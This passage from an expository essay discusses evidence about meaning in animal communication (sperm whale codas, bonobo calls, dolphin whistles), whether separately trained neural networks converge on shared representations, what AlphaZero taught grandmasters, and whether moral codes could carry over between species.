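Researchers had mostly studied the number and spacing of clicks in a coda. Project CETI trained a neural network to imitate codas, and the results suggested that the sound of the clicks might matter too. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, followed this up with recordings from tags attached to whales by suction cups. They removed the silences between clicks and found two kinds of coda. Below 10 kilohertz, one kind had a single strong frequency, at about 5,800 hertz on average, and the other had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. They named these *a*-codas and *i*-codas, because people also produce different vowels by changing which frequencies resonate in the mouth and throat.

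In 78 per cent of 1,375 codas, every click was of the same kind. Beguš and colleagues take this as a sign that whales control which kind they make, since random variation would mix the two kinds within a coda more often. The frequencies rose with depth (correlation 0.59), probably because pressure shrinks the air sac in which the sound resonates, but whales made both kinds of coda at various depths, so depth alone does not seem to explain the difference. When two whales wore tags at the same time, both tags recorded much the same pattern, so the tag's position probably did not cause the pattern.

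In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Rendell calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". Each click consists of several pulses in quick succession, and he thinks these may create ripples in the recording that look like an extra frequency. Gašper Beguš, the linguist who led the study, replied that his team had been very careful and had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, a result they had not yet published. Stephanie King, another marine biologist, suspects that the pattern reflects how alert or relaxed a whale is, and Shane Gero, one of Beguš's coauthors, agrees that it may.

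*How articulate are the whales*, a re-analysis of the public data, began as an attempt to show that the two kinds of coda depended on the researchers' choice of settings. Its author tried many other settings and found that they made little difference. He concluded that the two kinds are real but that whales do not produce them on purpose. He attributed them to interference between the part of each click that leaves the head directly and the part that first bounces off an air sac, and argued that no muscle could reshape a five-millisecond click. Commenters answered that a whale need only change the shape of its head between clicks or between codas, which leaves much more time. He granted that this was not completely implausible but thought it a very ambitious claim.

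The muscle argument therefore fails as a general refutation, but an echo inside the head could still cause the pattern. Other whales would hear that echo as part of the sound, so the pattern could be meaningful even if an echo produces it. Its meaning depends on whether whales vary the pattern in a regular way and whether other whales react to it.

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that coda vowels vary in regular ways. Shavit-Weiner reports in *Sperm whale clicks contain vowel-like patterns similar to human speech* that the researchers started with 3,948 codas from 15 whales and analysed the 1,144 clearest. The *a*-codas were generally longer than the *i*-codas, and the *i*-codas came in a short and a long form. Some rhythms had about as many *a*-codas as *i*-codas, while others had mostly *a*-codas. When a click at the edge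 of a coda did not match the rest, it often matched the neighbouring coda. Similarly, in human speech, the "n" of "ten" often becomes an "m" in "ten pounds" because the lips are already getting ready for the "p".

These patterns make a recording artefact less likely, because an artefact would not obviously produce two lengths of *i*-coda. They are weaker evidence of anything like words. Human speakers also tend to make "ah" longer than "ee", which phoneticians often attribute partly to the time it takes to open the jaw. If the whales' difference has a similar cause, it is evidence about the anatomy of their heads, not about what the codas mean. Beguš had told Spowart, a writer for his university, that the vowels suggested "a complexity that approaches human language". According to the more careful 2026 paper, nobody has established what codas mean.

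### Meaning inferred from context

To find out what a call means, researchers usually begin by noting when animals use it. In July 2026, Project CETI reported that sperm whales change their codas when ships are near. The analysis covered more than 1,000 codas from 15 tagged whales, according to Popular Science's *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*. Near ships, the clicks in a coda came closer together and *a*-codas became more common. The researchers could therefore predict from the codas whether a ship was present, and click timing was the best predictor.

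A human listener can learn something about ships from a coda even if other whales do not, so the change in the codas does not show that the whales were talking about ships. Similarly, we can tell from a woman's raised voice on the phone that she is in a noisy bar, even if she is talking about her mother's birthday. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, also makes the comparison with a bar. The change may also reflect stress.

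In a 2025 study, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 calls and call combinations recorded from 30 adult bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each, they noted about 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They then used a method that linguists developed for human words, which places words with similar contexts close together on a kind of map. This let them compare the position of a combination with the positions of the individual calls in it.

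The bonobos had four call combinations whose meaning seemed to depend on the meanings of the parts. In three of them, one part seemed to modify the other. The researchers explain the difference with the phrases "blond dancer" and "bad dancer". A blond dancer is blond and dances, but a bad dancer need not be a bad person, because "bad" applies only to the dancing. For example, in tense social situations, bonobos combined a peep, which the researchers glossed as something like "I would like to", with a whistle, which they glossed as "let's stay together".

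The bonobo study gives better evidence of meaning than anyone has for sperm whales, because it connects particular call combinations with particular situations. But people chose the 300 features, and a bonobo may attend to something not on the list. The English glosses are paraphrases and probably lose a good deal of the meaning. Berthet and her colleagues did not play the combinations back to other bonobos, so they inferred from the callers' circumstances what listeners would understand.

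### Playing the calls back

In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded or artificial call when its usual cause is absent, and watch how the listeners respond. In 2016, Toshitaka Suzuki, David Wheatcroft and Michael Griesser reported doing this with Japanese tits. These birds have a call, ABC, that makes others look around for danger, and another, D, that makes them approach. When the researchers played ABC followed by D, the birds did both, but they seldom did either when the order was reversed. So the order matters to the listeners, which recording the birds' calls could not have established by itself.

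Even a playback experiment leaves the meaning partly open. A bird that scans the trees when it hears ABC may take it to mean "hawk", "danger" or "look around", and its response fits all three. Further playbacks could rule some of these out, for example by testing whether the bird looks up or down.

Playback experiments with whales and dolphins have worked best with names or something like names. Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle. Stephanie King and Vincent Janik reported in 2013 that wild dolphins called back when they heard an artificial copy of their own signature whistle, but seldom when they heard a copy of another dolphin's. Laela Sayigh and her colleagues have since found more than twenty other whistle types shared by several dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida. In early playbacks, dolphins mostly swam away from one of these types, so it may be an alarm, though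 the team first reported this in a preprint.

Language models have not yet added to what anyone knows about the meaning of dolphin sounds. In 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, a model with about 400 million parameters, trained on recordings that Denise Herzing's Wild Dolphin Project has collected of Atlantic spotted dolphins since 1985. It predicts which sound is likely to come next, much as a text model predicts the next word. It may find patterns that people have missed, but it can predict the next sound without anyone knowing what the sounds mean. Herzing warns against reading too much into such patterns. She told Science News that unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s had halted research on their communication for a long time, and that "vowel" was a misleading word for what the whales do.

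Her own project takes a different approach, closer to Juba and Sudan's. Divers carry a device that plays invented whistles for things dolphins like to play with, such as scarves and seaweed. The divers pass these objects to one another while the dolphins watch. A dolphin that copied the whistle for a scarf would get the scarf, and both sides could see whether the request had worked. The divers and dolphins would then share one or two useful signals, but the divers would know no more than before about what dolphins say to each other.

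Project CETI hopes to understand and use about twenty sperm whale expressions by 2031, including ones for diving and sleep, according to Gizmodo's *Sperm Whales Speak With a Complex Alphabet and Even Have 'Vowels'*. This would require playing sounds to the whales. Sharma and colleagues urge caution because the whales off Dominica are few and such experiments might have lasting effects on them. They add that researchers must know which features of a coda matter before they can design a fair test. One obvious test would be to play whales the same coda twice, with the same number and timing of clicks, but once in its *a* form and once in its *i* form. If the whales responded differently, King and Rendell would have to accept that whales notice the difference. Researchers would still have to find out whether the difference was more like a change of word or a change of mood.

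## Evidence from artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Researchers can read every one of those numbers, which lets them look for the distinctions a network makes. Nobody can look inside a whale in this way to see whether it tells sharks from salmon as English speakers do. For each picture or sentence it receives, a network produces a long list of numbers called an embedding, and it gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. If networks that learned separately arrange things in the same way, that is some evidence that the arrangement comes from the world and not from the learner. If a network has a concept that people lack, researchers can try to teach it to people.

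### Whether separate networks arrange things alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola claimed that networks trained on different data for different tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". As networks become more capable, the embeddings of those trained on pictures become more similar to the embeddings of those trained on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows cast on a wall. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and texts to the shadows, and think that networks are learning to represent the world that produces both.

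Their theoretical argument starts from how often things happen together. Suppose there is lightning in 1 per cent of all minutes, thunder in 1 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.01 per cent of minutes, so they coincide fifty times as often as they would by chance. Some common training methods push a network's embeddings to reflect such ratios. A network trained on films of storms and one trained on diaries about them should therefore both learn the same ratio, fifty. But the argument depends on every event leaving its own distinct trace in every kind of data, and diarists do not record every flash of lightning. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, add that much writing does not record observations.

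To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues mainly checked whether two networks give the same things the same neighbours. Here is a toy example with five items, which each network places along a line. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

| Item | Position in picture network | Nearest neighbour | Position in text network | Nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pear | 0 | apple | 0 | apple |
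| Apple | 3 | tomato | 1 | pear |
| Tomato | 4 | apple | 3 | apple |
| Hammer | 10 | nail | 30 | nail |
| Nail | 12 | hammer | 31 | hammer |

The picture network puts the apple closest to the tomato, perhaps because both are round and red, while the text network puts it closest to the pear. The other four items have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two arrangements were unrelated, each item would have a one in four chance of having the same nearest neighbour in both, so the expected overlap would be 0.25. With *n* items and *k* neighbours each, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1). The measure ignores distances, so it doesn't matter that the hammer is 6 steps from the tomato in one network and 27 in the other.

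Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their matching texts, and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its text's ten nearest neighbours in a language network. The best pairs of networks had an overlap of about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

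Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far the fruit is from the tools. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores on these measures rise with the size of the networks even when their embeddings are unrelated. Two sets of random embeddings can look alike if each embedding contains more numbers than there are items to compare. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to try, so their best score is higher by chance.

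To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the texts, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and calculated the score each time. They took as their threshold the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. An observed score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.10, but 0.08 if it is 0.35.

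Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of networks, each with one vision network and one language network. The correlation between a popular measure of the overall layout and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but that there is little evidence they converge on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

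The networks in this test date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best. Some of the vision networks had learned from captions, so they were not fully separate from language. Newer networks often learn from pictures and text together, which makes them even less suitable for such a test.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differed in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas the other measures are global and depend on distances. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it connects all the items using links with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links the two networks share. In the toy example, the networks share all four links: pear to apple, apple to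 tomato, tomato to hammer and hammer to nail. On the same kind of test with 204 pairs, this overlap also rose with the networks' ability, even after correction.

But this measure is less global than it sounds, because the shortest set of links always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. At least half of the links are therefore local. In the toy example, the only other link is the one from tomato to hammer. The correlation of 0.968 between the new measure and neighbour overlap is therefore unsurprising.

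You and colleagues then gave links less weight when their lengths differed between the networks. On the mildest setting, a link twice as long in one network as in the other, after allowing for overall scale, counted for half. On the next setting, it counted for about a thousandth. Agreement fell to about 85 per cent of its original level on the mildest setting, between 35 and 39 per cent on the next, and about 6 per cent on the one after that. It also rose less with ability as the settings became stricter. So networks match better on neighbours than on distances. Still, these figures suggest that the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by only 10 or 20 per cent, which is close enough for many purposes.

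Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest a possible explanation for this pattern: good networks agree on which attributes things have but give those attributes different weights. Apples are red fruits, for example, and a network that gives more weight to colour will place them closer to tomatoes. Things that share many attributes will be neighbours in most networks, but the distances between them will vary. Bangachev and colleagues also found that networks agree more about common words than rare ones, so networks may agree mainly about things for which they have plenty of data. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's embedding shrinks with the square root of its frequency, so a word that is a hundred times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

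### Translating between networks and between brains

If two networks arrange things alike, it should be possible to translate between them by matching the arrangements, even without knowing which embeddings correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris did this with networks that embed text. Their program, vec2vec, learned to convert each network's embeddings into a common form and then into the other network's embeddings, without ever receiving the same text embedded by both. The translations had to resemble the other network's real embeddings, and translating one back had to return roughly the original.

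According to Ramidi and Scharp, the similarity between the translations and the correct embeddings reached about 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The translations also kept enough information to reconstruct parts of the original text. This is much like translating whale communication by eavesdropping, but the two networks had far more in common than humans and whales do, because both had learned from human writing.

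In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried something similar with people. They used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained a program to turn scans of the same photograph into similar embeddings. They then looked for a way to rotate one person's embeddings onto another's, although the two people had seen different photographs. To find it, they grouped each person's embeddings into clusters, matched clusters across the two people by their relations to the other clusters, and gradually refined the match.

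They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen but that they had not used to find the rotations. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method picked out a second person's response to it 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. This rose to 82 per cent when they fitted all eight people into one common space, and was 88 per cent when they learned the rotations from photographs that both people had seen.

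Translating from a machine to a person was harder than translating between people. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues translated the embeddings of four artificial networks into people's brain embeddings, the best network reached 51 per cent, even though the translations were learned from matched examples. When the translations were restricted to near-rotations, the best result was 29 per cent. The same kind of program produced all eight people's embeddings, which could have made them more alike and may explain part of this gap.

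People also share a visual system, so their agreement is little evidence about other species. Ramidi and Scharp describe a 2014 study by Radoslaw Cichy, Dimitrios Pantazis and Aude Oliva that compared humans with macaque monkeys. For 92 pictures of objects, the pattern of similarities in human brain activity resembled the pattern in macaque recordings. But macaques are fairly close relatives of ours with very similar eyes. The same result in an octopus would be much better evidence of what any seeing creature must represent.

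### What the agreement shows

Even perfect agreement between two networks' embeddings would not show what the embeddings represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to networks a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about brains. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a badly lit picture of a horse. The state might represent dogs, so that the network is wrong about the horse, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses, so that the network is right every time. A second network with the same pattern has the same ambiguity, so comparing the two does not settle what the state represents. This is a version of Quine's "gavagai" problem, in which a linguist cannot determine what a speaker's word refers to, except that researchers can also inspect the network's internal states.

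Landau and Keren think that what a network's internal state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If a state leads the network to write "dog", and training has rewarded it for doing so when there was a dog, there is a reason to call it a mistake when a horse triggers the same state. To find out what networks represent, researchers would therefore have to trace how networks use their internal states, as well as measure how similar those states are.

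Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share much of their structure but deny that this must be the fundamental structure of reality. Networks trained on English text, Portuguese text or pictures all place dragons near serpents and monsters, though dragons don't exist. This agreement comes from people, who have told and illustrated the same stories for centuries. Ramidi and Scharp think the agreement about dogs has a similar explanation, except that the people who wrote the texts and took the pictures had also encountered real dogs.

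The networks' data also reflect human biology in less obvious ways. An ordinary photograph records light between about 380 and 780 nanometres, because that is what people can see, so it leaves out the ultraviolet markings on flowers that guide bees. It is also usually taken from the height of a human head. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing. A network trained on such data learns about the human Umwelt, however different its circuits are from a brain.

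Lorenz compared different species to independent witnesses whose accounts broadly agree. Networks trained on human text and images are not independent in this way, because they all learn from human data, and they might agree just as well if the human view were mistaken. Their agreement does show that the structure they find is really in the data, since very different learning procedures can extract it, but not that an extraterrestrial with other senses and interests would find it. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training networks on simulated worlds whose structure the researchers know, and comparing networks with data from other species.

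### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learns more independently, but it only learns board games. People invented chess and designed the program, but it learned which moves are good by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

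A preprint of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, explains the method. AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The researchers started with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since the stronger one might know something relevant. They then compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences it rejected, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's internal numbers such that, at every step,

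**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

Here **z**⁺ is the list of internal numbers for a position in the chosen sequence, and **z**⁻ is the list for the corresponding position in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A direction that satisfies this condition measures something that the chosen sequence has more of than the rejected one. For something that AlphaZero's moves serve to prevent, the inequality is reversed. The researchers looked for a direction that met the condition using as few of the internal numbers as possible, and treated it as a candidate concept.

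Many candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For this they picked a version that, before training, chose the same move as the later one less than a fifth of the time in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

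To test for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than from its responses to the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is unusual in a sample of human games, but some players may still know it and rarely have a chance to use it.

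Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, along with the continuations it had calculated, but got no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
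| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterward. All four improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have learned something more general, such as taking odd-looking moves seriously in puzzles set by AlphaZero. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this. The published version describes the human study as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

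In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke an enemy pawn into attacking it, and planned to retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helps because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around the enemy king. In one continuation, AlphaZero can then give up its queen and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. He or she had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

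People already knew how to provoke pawns and sacrifice queens, but the way AlphaZero combined these ideas seemed new. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's priorities often differ from people's because it gives less weight to how many pieces it has and more to space and how active the pieces are. In one failed case, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. The researchers marked these answers wrong, but the players may have understood the reason for the move without agreeing with it.

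The study gives some evidence that people can learn a concept that arose in a machine, at least when it is close to concepts they already have. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would be unable to learn, because the researchers selected teachable ones.

### Concepts that people might never acquire

Machines may have some alien concepts, which people could not learn however well they were taught. The best candidates so far come from image recognition. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas, Aleksander Madry and colleagues made changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that caused a network to mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network on many such pictures. The labels looked random to people, but the new network correctly classified more than half of a set of ordinary photographs, compared with the tenth expected from guessing.

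The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in photographs, although people don't notice them. Researchers can produce these patterns and predict their effects but can't say what they are, so this is designation without interpretation. It is not yet evidence of cognitive closure, because a suitable instrument might make the patterns visible, as instruments already do with ultraviolet light.

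In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts. They give each new word its own embedding in a language model, and adjust only that embedding until the model responds to the word as they want. One of their words controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

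Both of these words stand for ideas that people already have. A word for a concept foreign to people would let them refer to the concept and control the model, but they might still not know what the word meant. They could perhaps learn more by using the word in conversation with the model, which could correct their mistakes. People blind from birth learn a great deal about words like "sparkle" by talking to sighted people, though they have far more in common with sighted people than humans have with a model.

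In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues made a more general argument for what they call xeno-representations, which are roughly representations in a machine that human concepts cannot capture. The argument relies on there being more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all descriptions, starting with the shortest. Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that no list can include every way of dividing an infinite collection in two, so most of these divisions have no description.

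A similar problem arises with finite collections if descriptions have to be short. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to sort a hundred photographs into two labelled groups, but only about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters and spaces. Even if every string, including the meaningless ones, described a different sorting, only about one sorting in thirty would have a description of that length.

This counting is correct, but it does not show that any model uses a distinction that people cannot express. A real network with seven billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, fits in a 14-gigabyte file. That file, together with the program that runs it, is a finite description of every distinction the network draws. The same counting argument applies to human brains, and nobody concludes from it that people cannot understand each other.

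Nobody can understand a network by reading 14 gigabytes of numbers. A more modest claim is that some networks use distinctions with no description short enough for a person to grasp. This may be true, but counting the possible distinctions does not establish it either. Most ways of sorting a hundred photographs follow no pattern, so a network could learn them only by memorising them. If a network also sorts new photographs correctly, it must have found some regularity, which makes a description shorter than a complete list possible, though that description might still be too long for a person to grasp.

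Chess may provide an example of a concept that people lack. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and in some of these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can follow each move but can't make out a plan. There may be a plan that nobody has recognised, or there may be only a huge list of facts about which positions are won. But the computers found these wins by exhaustive calculation and stored the results in tables, so the wins do not show that a neural network has a concept people lack.

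People can also learn a distinction without having it described to them. Most people recognise hundreds of faces that they could not describe well enough for a stranger to pick out. They learned these faces by looking, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without an explanation in words.

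## Arguments over whether moral codes carry over between species

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's moves partly because those moves served their own aim of winning at chess. Two species may not share aims. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees, whose workers kill their brothers and whose queens kill their fertile daughters. He had hardly any doubt that unmarried women would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would interfere.

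Darwin still credited such creatures with a conscience, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect was as well developed as ours, though it might feel obliged to do very different things. When the writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that his example reversed the principles of social duty, he replied that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had practised infanticide. The two men disagreed about whether better reasoning would change the bees' values or only help the bees act on them.

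### From inherited biases to separate moralities

Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, drew a stronger conclusion than Darwin had. Michael Ruse was a philosopher and E. O. Wilson a biologist who had spent much of his life studying ants. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection can favour helping others. Genes for helping relatives spread because relatives carry copies of them, and helping a stranger pays if the stranger is likely to return the favour.
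2. The human mind does not start out blank. It develops under "epigenetic rules", which are inherited biases that make some thoughts and choices easier to acquire than others. For example, people readily develop phobias of snakes and heights but rarely of cars or electric sockets.
3. Some of these biases concern right and wrong. Children who live in close contact until the age of about six rarely feel attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated, and Ruse and Wilson think that taboos on incest grew out of this inhibition.
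4. Moral biases work better when people don't recognise them as biases. Someone who believes that an objective morality binds everyone will cooperate more reliably than someone who keeps calculating what he stands to gain.
5. The biases result from the peculiar history of one species, so another intelligent species would probably have different biases and different ethical premises.
6. Ethical premises make sense only as mechanisms that are adaptive for the species that has them. Ruse and Wilson conclude that "the ethical code of one species cannot be translated into that of another", and that there are no moral principles outside the nature of particular species.

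Ruse and Wilson imagine intelligent aliens who consider it highly moral to eat one another, commit incest, kill their parents, eat each other's faeces and love darkness and decay. They think we might feel the same if we had not descended from apes that lived on the savanna.

This argument conflates three claims: that other intelligent species would have different norms, that humans could not understand those norms, and that no standard applies to both species. The first five steps support only the first claim, and they don't show how different the norms would be. Relatives share genes wherever genes exist, and returning favours is beneficial wherever individuals meet repeatedly. Ruse and Wilson themselves suggest that the human concern with fairness comes from the exchange of favours. Many social species might therefore develop something like fairness, even if their attitudes to decay differed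 from ours.

### Understanding a repellent code

Readers of Ruse and Wilson's list understand it well enough to be repelled. They could be repelled without knowing why anyone would do such things, but the reasons are not hard to supply. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said they would not do it for any money. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. Readers can see that both peoples were honouring their dead. A love of decay is harder to understand, but a species that laid its eggs in rotting wood might feel about a rotten log as people feel about a nursery. This comparison probably loses something, since we can't say how the log smells to them.

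We do not share the aliens' reasons, but that does not mean we fail to understand them. The neighbour who had lunch during the family's fast did not share the family's reasons either, but could understand them. Perhaps Ruse and Wilson meant only that a duty in one code may have no equivalent in another, so people could not adopt the alien code by matching its duties to their own. That may be true, but it only restates that the norms differ.

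Ruse and Wilson's own evidence also counts against a barrier to understanding. They cite Rosch's work with Dani speakers, who took about twice as long to learn colour words that did not fit the usual categories, but did learn them. An inherited bias can therefore make a concept hard to learn without making it impossible. Ruse and Wilson also call for a "comparative ethics" that would study the moral systems other intelligent species might have, to see where humans stand among them. That study would be impossible if alien moral codes made no sense in human terms.

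Ruse and Wilson give a separate argument that no standard applies to both species. They argue that evolution explains why people think as they do about right and wrong, and that people would think the same even if there were no moral truths independent of them. Such truths are therefore redundant. If there were any, they say, we would have no reason to suppose humans had found them, and for all we know cannibalism might be obligatory. This argument does not depend on whether we can understand aliens, and philosophers have since developed it much further.

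It also does not explain why the boundary should be the species. Ruse and Wilson say the biases are "relative only to the species", so no individual is free to invent his own morality. But they allow that moral biases might differ somewhat between human groups. If a code binds only those who share the biases behind it, it binds an alien who has them but not a human psychopath who lacks them.

### Duties that follow from being able to reason

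Kant would have said that the women in Darwin's example were wrong, however sincerely they believed in their duty. He judged an action by whether the person could will that everyone act on the principle behind it. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he won't. His plan works only because other people keep such promises. If everyone who needed money did what he does, nobody would believe the promise and he wouldn't get the loan. This reasoning doesn't depend on human feelings or biology, so it applies equally to aliens who lend and borrow. Kant also held that one must never treat a rational being merely as a means. If the brothers are rational too, their sisters may not kill them to save food for the colony.

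Kant allowed that rational beings might live in different ways. In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he imagined creatures on another planet who could think only aloud, and doubted that they could live in peace unless they were as pure as angels. He also based the duty to help others partly on the fact that everyone sometimes needs help, so a species whose members never needed it might have no such duty. Different species could therefore have different norms under a single moral standard, just as two countries can have different speed limits because their roads differ.

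The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to show, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), why a rational being has to accept such a standard. An animal that can't reflect acts on its strongest desire, but a reflective being can ask whether a desire gives her a reason to act. To answer, she needs some view of who she is, such as a mother or a doctor, that makes certain things worth doing. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything. She needs them because she is reflective, so if she values anything, she must value being reflective, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat her own humanity as a source of reasons while ignoring other people's.

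Korsgaard's argument would commit any alien that reflects on its desires to respecting us, whatever it evolved from, but the last step is doubtful. A mother can value her own child above everything without thinking that she must value all children equally. One of Darwin's sisters might likewise value her own power to reflect, see that her brother values his, and still not accept his wish to live as a reason for her. Korsgaard needs to get from understanding a reason to sharing it, and the publicity of reasons seems to guarantee only understanding. The Israeli philosopher David Enoch raised another problem in 2006. Even if every agent must accept certain norms, a creature could ask why it should be an agent and not something very similar that makes choices without accepting them.

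### Whether reasoning widens concern

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer accepts that altruism evolved among relatives and in small groups. But he argues that members of a group have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it suits me" will not persuade anyone else. They have to give reasons that do not depend on who is speaking, and it then becomes hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within the group. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who gets on to travel a short distance may end up much further along. Like Sidgwick, he would expect reasoning to take intelligent bees further too.

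The Transarcturians, a species invented by Koon (2021) in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, provide a good test. They are almost exactly like early twenty-first-century humans, except that they leave huge areas of their planet empty. When human explorers ask why, the ambassador says that nobody may enter these areas because they are forbidden, and seems surprised by the question. The explorers find large deposits of lead there and work out that the areas once held radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm. (The common form of thorium decays far too slowly for this, but the example does not depend on that detail.) Natural selection favoured individuals who stayed away, and their descendants experience this aversion as an obligation.

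Transarcturian philosophers argue about the obligation much as human philosophers argue about theirs. Some think everyone has a duty to keep out of the zones, which other duties can sometimes outweigh. Others think the aim should be to minimise the total time Transarcturians spend there. Reasoning can make a concern impartial without changing what it is about. The second group has already gone a long way up Singer's escalator, since it counts everyone's trespasses equally, but it is still concerned with trespassing and not with anyone's welfare.

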